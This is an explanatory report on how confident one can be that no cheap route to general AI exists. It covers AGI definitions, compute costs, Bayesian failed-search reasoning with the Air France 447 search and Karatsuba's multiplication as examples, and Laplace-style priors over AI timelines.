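# How confident can one be that no cheap route to general AI exists?

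## What does the claim that there is no cheap route say?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A cheap route, or shortcut, is any way to reach it that costs far less than the largest current AI projects, and some people are close to certain that there is none. The companies pursuing general AI spend enormous sums on computers. *The finances of AI*, a running account by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Many researchers think that general AI will come only through spending on this scale or beyond it. Others expect somebody to find a simple method that runs on hardware a hobbyist can buy.

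"There is no cheap route" can mean many different things, and some of these claims are much easier to defend than others. Whether someone is entitled to be confident depends on which claim they are making.

### What counts as general AI

In this report, general AI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including learning new kinds of work. A system that could do the work of every existing profession but could not learn a new one would not qualify.

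*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight competing definitions of general AI and shows that forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review discusses, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

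Some definitions use tests. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure it with test batteries that psychologists developed for people. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale and its GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the largest gaps. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets a considerably higher bar in *Foom & Doom 1*. His example of what current AI cannot do is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

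These differences affect how risky it is to deny that a cheap route exists. Suppose definition A requires less than definition B, so that whatever satisfies B also satisfies A. Then every route to B is also a route to A, so the cheapest route to A costs no more than the cheapest route to B and may cost far less. If any machine able to build up that company could also pass the psychologists' tests, then it is riskier to deny that a cheap system could ever pass the tests than to deny that one could ever build up the company.

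A loose definition also lets people raise the bar after a cheap system does well or lower it after one does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, points to a gap in test-based definitions, which do not state whether a system that performs only when prompted is good enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The requirement to learn new kinds of work partly answers that objection, though what counts as "nearly all" is still a matter of judgment.

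### What current systems cost

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, dominate the field. Each is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a parameter. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. To train a model, developers have it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. They then refine it with feedback from people and other AI systems, and with practice on specific tasks. After that, the parameters stay frozen, as the news site Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Running the model means using those parameters to respond to a request. Developers pay for training once per model and for running at every request.

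Training a model and running it both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single calculation, such as an addition. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, excluding the computation used to run it. Published figures usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch estimates that the run used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $490 million. It based these figures on public statements by xAI that are often vague, and it warns of significant uncertainty. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of late 2026 may well be several times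 bigger.

FLOP convert into dollars fairly simply. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. For the chips in their study, they assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, a hobbyist with $10,000 can rent 5,000 chip-hours and perform about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the Grok 4 run, so a shortcut at that budget would need a method good enough to make up the difference.

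### Four costs that "cheap" can mean

Training the first system is only one of the costs. Developers also have to pay for discovering the method, which takes salaries, experiments and many failures, and for running the system once it is trained. The cost of copying is what a follower pays to build a similar system after a pioneer has shown how.

Discovery can cost more than training. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating training data. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, explains that developers want to be sure of a method before betting on a large run. The remaining $4.5 billion is only a rough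 guide to the cost of discovery, since it omits salaries.

Running costs are also large, even though the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025. A hobbyist could not afford to use a general AI that cost a million dollars an hour to run, even if it cost little to train.

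The evidence on copying is thinner. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research and development over periods of about a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent. Followers can read the leaders' publications, study how their models behave, or train on their models' answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers, who need fewer experiments, should devote a larger share of their computing budget to final training runs. MiniMax devoted 23 percent, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, but Z.ai devoted only 12 percent, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Neither company was at the frontier, so these budgets show only what it costs to build models that are behind it.

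Whether one AI model took less computation than another can depend on whether discovery is counted as well as training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more in total once experiments are included.

Of the four costs, only the cost of discovery depends on the search as well as on the method. The same idea might cost one laboratory billions of dollars to find and cost someone else almost nothing. So a claim about the cost of discovery is about either what a search would cost on average or what searches have cost so far.

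### Three strengths of the claim

Even with the definition and the cost fixed, people who deny a cheap route may mean any of the following:

- Nobody knows of a cheap route now.
- Nobody will find one by a given date.
- No cheap route exists.

One can support the claim about present knowledge by looking at what researchers have built and published. This takes little theory, though some doubt remains about secret work. The claim about a date also needs a forecast of how many people will look, what tools they will have, and how soon one of them is likely to have the right idea. A forecast of what researchers will do doesn't help support the claim that no cheap route exists, because that claim has to cover every idea nobody has had yet, including those nobody will have for centuries.

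A person can be more confident that nobody will find a cheap route by a given date than that none exists. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a statement. If somebody has a credence of 30 percent that a cheap-to-train route exists, and thinks that an existing route has a 20 percent chance of being found by 2040, then the probability that somebody finds one by 2040 is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) This person should be 94 percent confident that nobody will find a cheap route by 2040, but only 70 percent confident that none exists. The 24-point difference is the probability that a route exists but nobody finds it by 2040, so it shouldn't be counted as confidence that none exists.

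"Exists" also needs a restriction. The claim concerns only methods that people could follow without already having the result. Otherwise a lucky guess would count as a route, which nobody who argues about shortcuts has in mind. A finished model is a file of numbers, so if general AI can run on a computer at all, some such file would be a general AI, and a person could type it in by extreme luck without training a model.

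### Who holds which view

Some people expect general AI to come only from very large models and budgets. Others, including Byrnes, think a simple, undiscovered learning algorithm would make most of that spending unnecessary. Byrnes guesses that training would take about one gaming graphics card. A third group, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, thinks machines cannot reach general intelligence no matter how much is spent.

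The claim that there is no cheap route to general AI requires believing that scale is necessary, as well as sufficient. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei as their example, who expect more computing power to carry current methods to general AI. These people believe that scale is sufficient, but they may have no view on whether a cheaper route would also work, so counting them all among those who think scale is required could overstate the size of that group.

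Not every critic of scaling believes there is a cheap route to general AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer reports. Sutskever is calling for new ideas and large machines together, and training would still be expensive if a new idea needed a giant data center.

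Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot reach general intelligence, which would mean that no route exists, cheap or otherwise. A count of people who are sure there is no cheap route can therefore include both people who expect general AI within a few years and people who expect it never. A credence that no cheap route exists is the sum of the credence that general AI is impossible for machines and the credence that it is possible but always expensive. Evidence that machines can do more than skeptics thought lowers the credence in impossibility, but it does not show whether the possible routes are cheap or expensive.

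### Why the denial is harder to support

The claim that no cheap route to general AI exists covers every learning method that people could devise, most of which nobody has written down. No single observation can establish it, because a failed project rules out only one method, or perhaps a family of similar ones. But if somebody trained a general AI on a home computer and others repeated the feat, that one example would settle the dispute about training cost, even if nobody understood why the method worked.

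Some claims that something doesn't exist are easy to support. Anyone can check that there is no piano in a room, because the room is small and pianos are hard to miss. Mathematicians can show that there is no largest prime number without checking every number, because one argument covers them all. But nobody can check every possible method for general AI, and no general argument against the cheap ones has won wide acceptance. Promising methods can also be hard to recognize, because a method that is one adjustment away from working may perform as badly in a test as a hopeless one.

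None of this is evidence that a cheap route exists. Those who believe in one have not produced it, and until somebody does, both sides are arguing about probabilities. A demonstration would prove the believers right. Without a proof that no cheap route exists, those who deny it can only show that one is increasingly unlikely, and much of their evidence comes from failed searches.

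## When does a failed search show that nothing is there?

A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist the more likely the search was to find it if it did. Someone who glances into a barn and sees no horse can be nearly sure that there is no horse, but the same glance gives almost no evidence about whether there are mice. Bayes's rule, a theorem about how to update a degree of belief on new evidence, quantifies this difference.

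### Bayes's rule and the failed-search formula

Let H be a hypothesis, such as "a cheap-to-train route to general AI exists", and let E be an observation. P(H) is the credence in H before the observation, or the prior. P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if H is true, and P(H | E) is the credence that someone should have in H after making it. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's rule:

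P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7. In this form the rule becomes:

new odds = old odds × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. An observation raises the credence in H if this ratio is above 1 and lowers it if it is below 1. If E is more likely when H is true than when H is false, then not seeing E is less likely when H is true, because the probabilities of seeing and not seeing E add up to 1. Absence of evidence therefore counts against a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis made that evidence more likely.

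To apply this to a search, let p be the prior that the thing exists and d the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found the thing if it existed. A search can fail because the thing exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The credence that the thing exists after a failed search is the share of that total in which the searchers missed it:

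new credence = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p is 30 percent and d is 50 percent, the thing would exist in 30 of 100 such searches, and searchers would find it in 15 of those and miss it in 15. In the other 70 there would be nothing to find, so 85 searches would fail in total. The thing would exist in 15 of those 85, or 17.6 percent. The formula assumes that searchers never report a find when nothing is there.

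| Prior | After a failure with d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 13.0% | 1.5% |

If a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that something exists, a failed search lowers that to 1 percent only if the search had about a 97.6 percent chance of finding the thing if it existed, which means missing it about once in 42 tries. Lowering the chance to 0.1 percent takes a search that would miss it about once in 428 tries.

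The detection probability depends on where people look as well as on how carefully they look. Suppose a historian has a credence of 30 percent that a lost manuscript survives, split evenly among three libraries. Her assistants search one library, with a 90 percent chance of finding the manuscript if it is there, and find nothing. Her credence that it is in that library falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, but her credence in each of the other two rises to 11 percent, so her overall credence that it survives falls only to 23.1 percent. If the manuscript survives, the search had only a 30 percent chance of finding it, because it covered one of the three libraries. Similarly, a very thorough search within one family of AI methods may, if it fails, be only weak evidence for a claim about all methods.

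### When an argument from ignorance is legitimate

Critics often dismiss an inference from a failed search as an argument from ignorance. John Locke described such arguments in 1690, in a passage that the reference entry *Argument From Ignorance* reprints. One debater demands that the other accept an alleged proof or produce a better one. Locke objected that an opponent's inability to offer something better doesn't make the first debater right. "Show me a cheap route or admit that there isn't one" is a similar demand. Textbooks now use the name more broadly. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* defines the fallacy as treating a claim as true simply because nobody has proved it false, or as false simply because nobody has proved it true.

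An argument can avoid the fallacy by adding a premise about the search. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed this one: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it. With that premise, the lack of evidence refutes the claim outright. This is the special case in which the detection probability is 100 percent. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, extends the analysis to cases where evidence is only probable. He shows that a failure to find evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis under three conditions:

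- The person is not already certain that the hypothesis is true.
- The evidence sought is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
- The person takes everything else they know into account.

Stephens illustrates the last condition with a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin covers up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came, so their absence is not evidence. Someone who never looks outside also learns nothing from not having seen tracks. Stephens insists that the person must have searched. In his example, nobody has investigated a drug's side effects, so the lack of reported side effects is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

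He also suggests why people keep repeating that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Some mean that an unproved claim may still be true, which is logically correct. Others are thinking of medical trials, where a badly designed study can find no difference between a drug and a placebo even though the drug works. In a trial, the detection probability is the chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call the trial's power.

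Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples of this argument are weak rather than unsound. Much of the literature uses a stricter principle, that an argument from ignorance is acceptable only if the claim, were it true, would be known to be true. However, *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents some arguments as cogent even where this principle need not hold. On the Bayesian account, a failed search that had a 20 percent chance of detecting its target is still weak evidence that the target is absent.

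### How much does absence prove?

Philosophers who accept the mathematics still disagree about how to describe a failed search. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, rejects the slogan most firmly. He cites a congressional hearing in February 1942 about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Warren thought a fifth column, a hidden group working for the enemy, was waiting for its moment. Yudkowsky objects that if sabotage would have been evidence for a fifth column, the lack of sabotage had to be evidence against one.

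Part of Warren's reasoning can be defended. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there is a disciplined fifth column, a disorganized one, or none. A disorganized group would have committed small acts of sabotage by now, while a disciplined group would have waited. If no sabotage has occurred, the probability of a disciplined group rises from a third to a half, but the probability of any fifth column falls from two thirds to a half. Believers in a cheap route to general AI argue similarly when they say that past failures only show how subtle the method must be. They may be right that any such method is subtle, but the failures should still make them less confident that one exists.

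In a 2009 paper, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober agrees that the slogan is false if taken literally, but he reads it charitably as the claim that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence. His main case is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Few animals leave fossils and diggers find few of those, so failing to find an intermediate barely weakens the case that the two species share an ancestor. Sober also measures evidence differently from Stephens. He uses only the likelihoods, which measure which hypothesis an observation favors and how strongly. Stephens adds a prior, so he can say that a person's credence should fall, though he admits that his argument does not show by how much.

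In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, Strevens (2008) thinks the slogan contains a better point. To weigh the expedition's failure, a scientist needs the probability of finding no fossil if the intermediate form existed. That probability depends on where the animals lived, how they died, how the rock formed and where the expedition dug, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. So they agree that the failure is evidence against the intermediate form, but not on how strong it is, which is why Strevens calls it subjective evidence. He notes that without agreement on its strength, nobody can tell whether the form probably never existed or whether people have not looked nearly hard enough.

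One fossil proves that an intermediate form existed, however unlikely people thought the expedition was to find it. Likewise, one working example would prove that a cheap route to general AI exists. But after a string of failures, two people who both started out thinking there was a 30 percent chance that such a route exists can end up far apart. Suppose one thinks the efforts had a 30 percent chance of finding an existing route and the other thinks they had a 95 percent chance. The first should now put the chance that a route exists at 23 percent, and the second at 2 percent.

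Failed searches still have some value despite Strevens's objection, but anyone who cites them to support near-certainty has to defend a detection probability, because the conclusion depends heavily on that number.

### Searches that share an error

People who defend a high detection probability usually point to the number of attempts, because many weak searches can add up to a strong one. Suppose ten teams look for something, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If their chances are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent, so their combined detection probability is 89.3 percent. If all ten fail, a 30 percent prior that it exists falls to 4.4 percent.

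Independence means that one team's failure does not change the chances of the others. It breaks down when all the teams rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that all of them are looking in the wrong place, where they cannot succeed, and that each otherwise has its 20 percent chance. If the thing exists, all ten now miss it with this probability:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰ = 46.4 percent

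The credence that it exists falls only to 16.6 percent. Ten more failures bring it down to 14.8 percent. With any number of teams it never goes below:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 14.6 percent

Some of the difference arises because each team's overall chance of success is now 12 percent instead of 20. Ten independent teams with a 12 percent chance each would lower the credence to 10.7 percent, so the rest of the difference comes from the shared error, which matters more as the number of teams grows. A hundred independent teams at 12 percent would almost rule the thing out, while a hundred teams with the shared error would leave the credence at 14.6 percent.

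Shared errors limit how far repeated failures can lower the credence that such a route exists. If p is the starting credence and c is the chance that the searchers share an error that makes success impossible, the credence cannot fall below pc ÷ (1 − p + pc). Someone who starts at 30 percent can get down to 1 percent only if c is less than about 2.4 percent, so they must already be nearly certain that the searchers share no such error. Another failed search lowers the credence most if it drops an assumption that the earlier searches shared, and adds little if it repeats their approach.

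Failures are also evidence about the shared error. In the example, if the thing exists, the probability that the teams were looking in the wrong place starts at 40 percent and rises to 86 percent after ten failures. This increase is legitimate as long as the probability that the thing exists also falls, as it does here, from 30 percent to 16.6 percent.

### The search for Air France 447

In June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Surface searchers found no debris for almost six days, and three underwater searches over the following year failed to find the wreck. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, then asked a team of analysts to map the probability that the wreck lay at each point on the seabed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how they made the map.

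The BEA had calculated that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Inside that circle, the team combined three distributions for the wreck's location: an even spread (weighted 35 percent), a pattern drawn from nine earlier accidents in which planes went out of control at cruising altitude (35 percent), and a simulation that traced the recovered bodies' drift backward through the winds and currents (30 percent). They represented the result as 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

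This applies the failed-search formula to each point, except that the analysts assumed the wreck was definitely in the circle. Each failure therefore moved probability from water already searched to water not yet searched. When the thing sought may not exist, some of the probability moves instead to the possibility that it doesn't.

According to the team's model, aircraft and ships were unlikely to have missed all the debris for so long, so the team assigned a 70 percent chance that the surface search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The search's failure could therefore reduce the weight of a spot by at most 30 percent before rescaling, however well the search seemed to have covered it. The team was more confident in the two sonar searches, which had picked up objects as small as oil drums, and assumed that each had a 90 percent chance of detecting the wreck if it lay in the area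 covered.

The remaining search caused the most trouble. Each of the plane's two flight recorders had a beacon that was supposed to emit sound under water, and two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days. The team estimated that the ships had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 meters of their path, and that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92 percent. If they survived or failed together, it was 72 percent. The team gave the second case three quarters of the weight and arrived at 77 percent.

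The ships had passed within range of the wreck. The BEA later recovered one beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash, in which case the ships could not have heard them. By giving the listening search a 77 percent chance of detecting the beacons, the team had lowered the probability of the area where the wreck lay. They had doubts about the beacons at the time, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. In 2011 searchers started near the center of the circle and found the wreck in about a week.

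The 2010 search had relied on a more confident estimate from a group of oceanographers, who recommended a rectangle that they gave a 95 percent chance of containing the wreck. The wreck was outside it. Stone and colleagues think that not using Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, is less sure that the method deserves the credit. A Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that people put into it, and he points out that searchers who had ruled out the area already covered would never have found the wreck. In the formula, if the detection probability is set to 100 percent, a failed search reduces the credence to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

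Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two maps. The team's figures imply a 16 percent chance that both beacons were dead before the search began. If the wreck was within range, the chance of hearing nothing was 23 percent, and dead beacons accounted for 16 of those 23 points. So if the wreck was in the area where the ships had heard nothing, there was about a 70 percent chance that both beacons were dead. The analysts could make these estimates because they had data on beacon survival in earlier crashes. Nobody has comparable data on how often a whole field of researchers shares a mistaken assumption about how to build general AI.

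## If a shortcut existed, would someone have found it by now?

In the autumn of 1960, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar at Moscow State University that no method of multiplying long numbers could be much faster than the one taught in school. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n² steps. People have multiplied this way for some 4,000 years. According to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, Kolmogorov thought someone would already have found a better method if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, proved him wrong within a week, according to Scientific American.

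Karatsuba's trick replaces one multiplication with a few additions. To multiply 47 by 82, the school method needs four products of digits: 4 × 8, 4 × 2, 7 × 8 and 7 × 2. Karatsuba's needs three:

- 4 × 8 = 32
- 7 × 2 = 14
- (4 + 7) × (8 + 2) = 110

Subtracting 32 and 14 from 110 leaves 64, which is the sum of the two products he skipped. The answer is 32 hundreds, 64 tens and 14 ones, or 3,854. With longer numbers, one splits each number in half, repeats the trick on the halves, and keeps splitting. The number of steps grows as n^1.585 instead of n². For million-digit numbers, that is about 300 times fewer steps, ignoring the extra additions.

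For numbers short enough to multiply by hand, the extra additions use up most of the saving. So the merchants and astronomers who multiplied for 4,000 years had little reason to look for such a method, and the computers that could benefit from it were less than 20 years old in 1960. Kolmogorov had treated the thousands of years people spent using multiplication as time spent searching for a faster method. He accepted the correction and presented Karatsuba and Ofman (1962), *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*, to the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

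### Multiplication since Karatsuba

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster way to multiply and conjectured a new limit. They proposed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers grows as n log n, where log n grows very slowly with n. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* reached that speed 50 years later, in 2021, but nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible. Their method is faster than its rivals only for numbers too long to have any practical use.

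On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript by an unreleased AI model that claims to beat n log n for integer multiplication, with the number of steps growing as n(log n)^(1−κ), where κ is a tiny positive number. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) raises κ to about 0.0000413. Even for numbers with a billion billion digits, that would save less than 0.02 percent of the steps, before counting any overhead. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter still called the manuscript's claim "probably the most shocking result" of the release, because very few people had expected anyone to break the n log n barrier.

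The claim is unconfirmed. Dağlı and colleagues assume OpenAI's proof is correct, and the computer-checked part of their paper covers only the arithmetic of their own improvement. Spiizer and Steiner (2026), in *Long rational and Gaussian integer multiplication*, list the manuscript among the known methods without assessing it. OpenAI released machine-checkable proofs for only 127 of the 372 problems it says its model solved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*.

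If the proof is correct, leading mathematicians have twice been wrong about the limit for one of the oldest calculations. But a shortcut to general AI would need an enormous saving, and this one is tiny. Spiizer and Steiner offer a more practical example. Programmers normally multiply complex numbers, which have two parts, by multiplying ordinary whole numbers. Spiizer and Steiner did the reverse, using complex multiplication to multiply whole numbers, and their program ran up to 29 percent faster than a standard library that programmers had spent decades optimizing.

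### The argument from failed efforts

Kolmogorov's reasoning has the same form as a common argument against a cheap route to general AI:

1. Many able people have searched for a cheap route.
2. If one existed, they would probably have found it by now.
3. They have not found one.

The argument from failed efforts is that someone would have found a shortcut by now if one existed, so there probably isn't one. Kolmogorov's version failed because hardly anyone had searched. In AI, people have seriously searched, so most of the dispute is about how likely they were to find a shortcut if one existed, which is the detection probability in the failed-search formula.

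The failure to find a shortcut so far is much stronger evidence against shortcuts that are easy to find than against shortcuts in general. Similarly, the lack of sabotage in 1942 was evidence against a disorganized fifth column but not against a disciplined one. The failures may show how hard the problem is, as some researchers say, without being much evidence that it is impossible.

### What are seventy failed years worth?

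AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so researchers have gone about 70 years without building general AI, cheaply or otherwise. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record like this into a forecast. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start by considering every chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row, averaged over all those chances, is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The probability of n + m failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that m more failures follow the n that have already happened, so:

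chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 10 ÷ 81, or 12 percent.

Calendar years are an odd measure of past effort, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. One could instead count units of effort, such as researcher-years. The formula then gives about a 50 percent chance of success over any period in which the total effort to date doubles, whether that takes 70 years or five. If the total doubles every five years, the chance of success within ten years is about 75 percent, compared with 12 percent when counting calendar years.

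None of these numbers can support the claim that no route exists, because Laplace's rule assumes that success is possible. The rule starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives a chance of exactly zero no probability. Even after a million failures, it gives a chance of success close to 100 percent over a long enough future.

Past failures can be evidence that no route exists only if that possibility has some probability at the start. Suppose it starts at 50 percent, and Laplace's rule applies if a route does exist. The probability of 70 straight failures is then 1 if there is no route and 1 in 71 if there is one, so the probability that there is no route rises from 50 percent to 98.6 percent.

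This apparently strong support for near-certainty depends on how the rule treats the first year. Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial, so this person must have thought in 1956 that if a cheap route existed, researchers had an even chance of finding it within a year. If we count days instead of years, the forecast for the next ten years hardly changes, but the credence that there is no cheap route jumps to 99.996 percent, even though the switch adds no evidence about AI.

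### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tackled this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). His method uses how long people have tried to build general AI and how fast their resources are growing, and deliberately ignores other evidence, such as how capable current systems look. Hence "semi-informative". Instead of accepting Laplace's 50 percent, Davidson makes the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial and defend it. If f is that chance, then:

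probability of n failures if success is possible = (1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f − 1 + n)

Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson compared general AI with other ambitious research goals and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, favoring about 1 in 300.

The table applies his formula to a cheap route, starting from a 50 percent credence that none exists.

| First-year chance if a route exists | Credence that none exists after 70 failed years | Chance that somebody finds one in the next ten years |
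|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 63.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51.7% | 0.4% |

Someone who starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 expects decades of failure anyway, so seventy years of it barely change their credence that no route exists. They can still be more than 99 percent sure that nobody will find a route in the next ten years, so the record supports a claim about the near future far better than a claim about existence. Under this formula, someone who starts out 50 percent sure that no route exists would need a first-year chance of 58 percent to end up 99 percent sure. Even the famously optimistic organizers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped only for a significant advance from a summer's work.

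Davidson's estimate covers the arrival of general AI by any route. A cheap route might be easier to stumble on, since trying one takes fewer people and less equipment. Someone who believes that could defend a first-year chance above 1 in 100. If the chance were 1 in 10, the credence that no cheap route exists would be about 90 percent.

Davidson also varied what counts as a trial. Besides calendar years, he tried researchers' working years and the computation used to develop AI. Both were growing fast, so these definitions fit more trials into each future year. His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of general AI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He did not mean this as a full forecast, because his method ignores most of what people know about AI. The range shows how much reasonable people can disagree when their only evidence is that past attempts have failed.

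### How long until the next big idea?

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used a similar rule to make the opposite case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argued against the claim that general AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, a basic approach different from today's language models. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that a situation which has lasted *a* years will last at least *t* more is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). This is Laplace's rule for a run of failures without the extra 1.

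The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally revolutionary idea, so Alexander's median estimate for the next one is nine more years. He dates modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2010, so his median estimate for another advance of that size is 16 more years. On his account, even people who think general AI needs another idea that big should see a 25 percent chance of getting it in the next three to five years, which is the first third of each period.

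Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, which would make the next one take longer. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep the pace steady, and that AI research has grown faster than any science before it. A new idea might also need years of development, as the transformer did before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Alexander thinks most of that time was spent building bigger systems, and the leading companies now have the computers to do this.

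Alexander's estimate depends a lot on which advances count. His own timeline lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, and a skeptic who thinks AI needs something as basic as the neural network itself, which he dates to the 1950s, would get a median estimate of around 70 years. Lindy's law, like Laplace's rule, also assumes that there is another idea to find. Even if there is, it may still need a lot of computing power. Alexander expects companies to run the next paradigm on the huge machines they already own, and he says past paradigms were useful because they let developers keep scaling up after an older approach stopped improving. His argument is a good reason not to be sure that no new idea will come soon, but it gives little reason to expect that idea to work on a home computer.

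### The case that somebody would have found it

The best defenders of the argument from failed efforts rely on a theory of how discovery works as well as a long record of failure. In a published 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that heavily funded technology rarely improves in one huge jump. In his view, somebody usually builds a worse but still valuable version before anyone builds an extremely good one, and that first version attracts investors and competitors who improve it in steps. Yudkowsky was less confident that researchers would notice valuable ideas before those ideas worked spectacularly.

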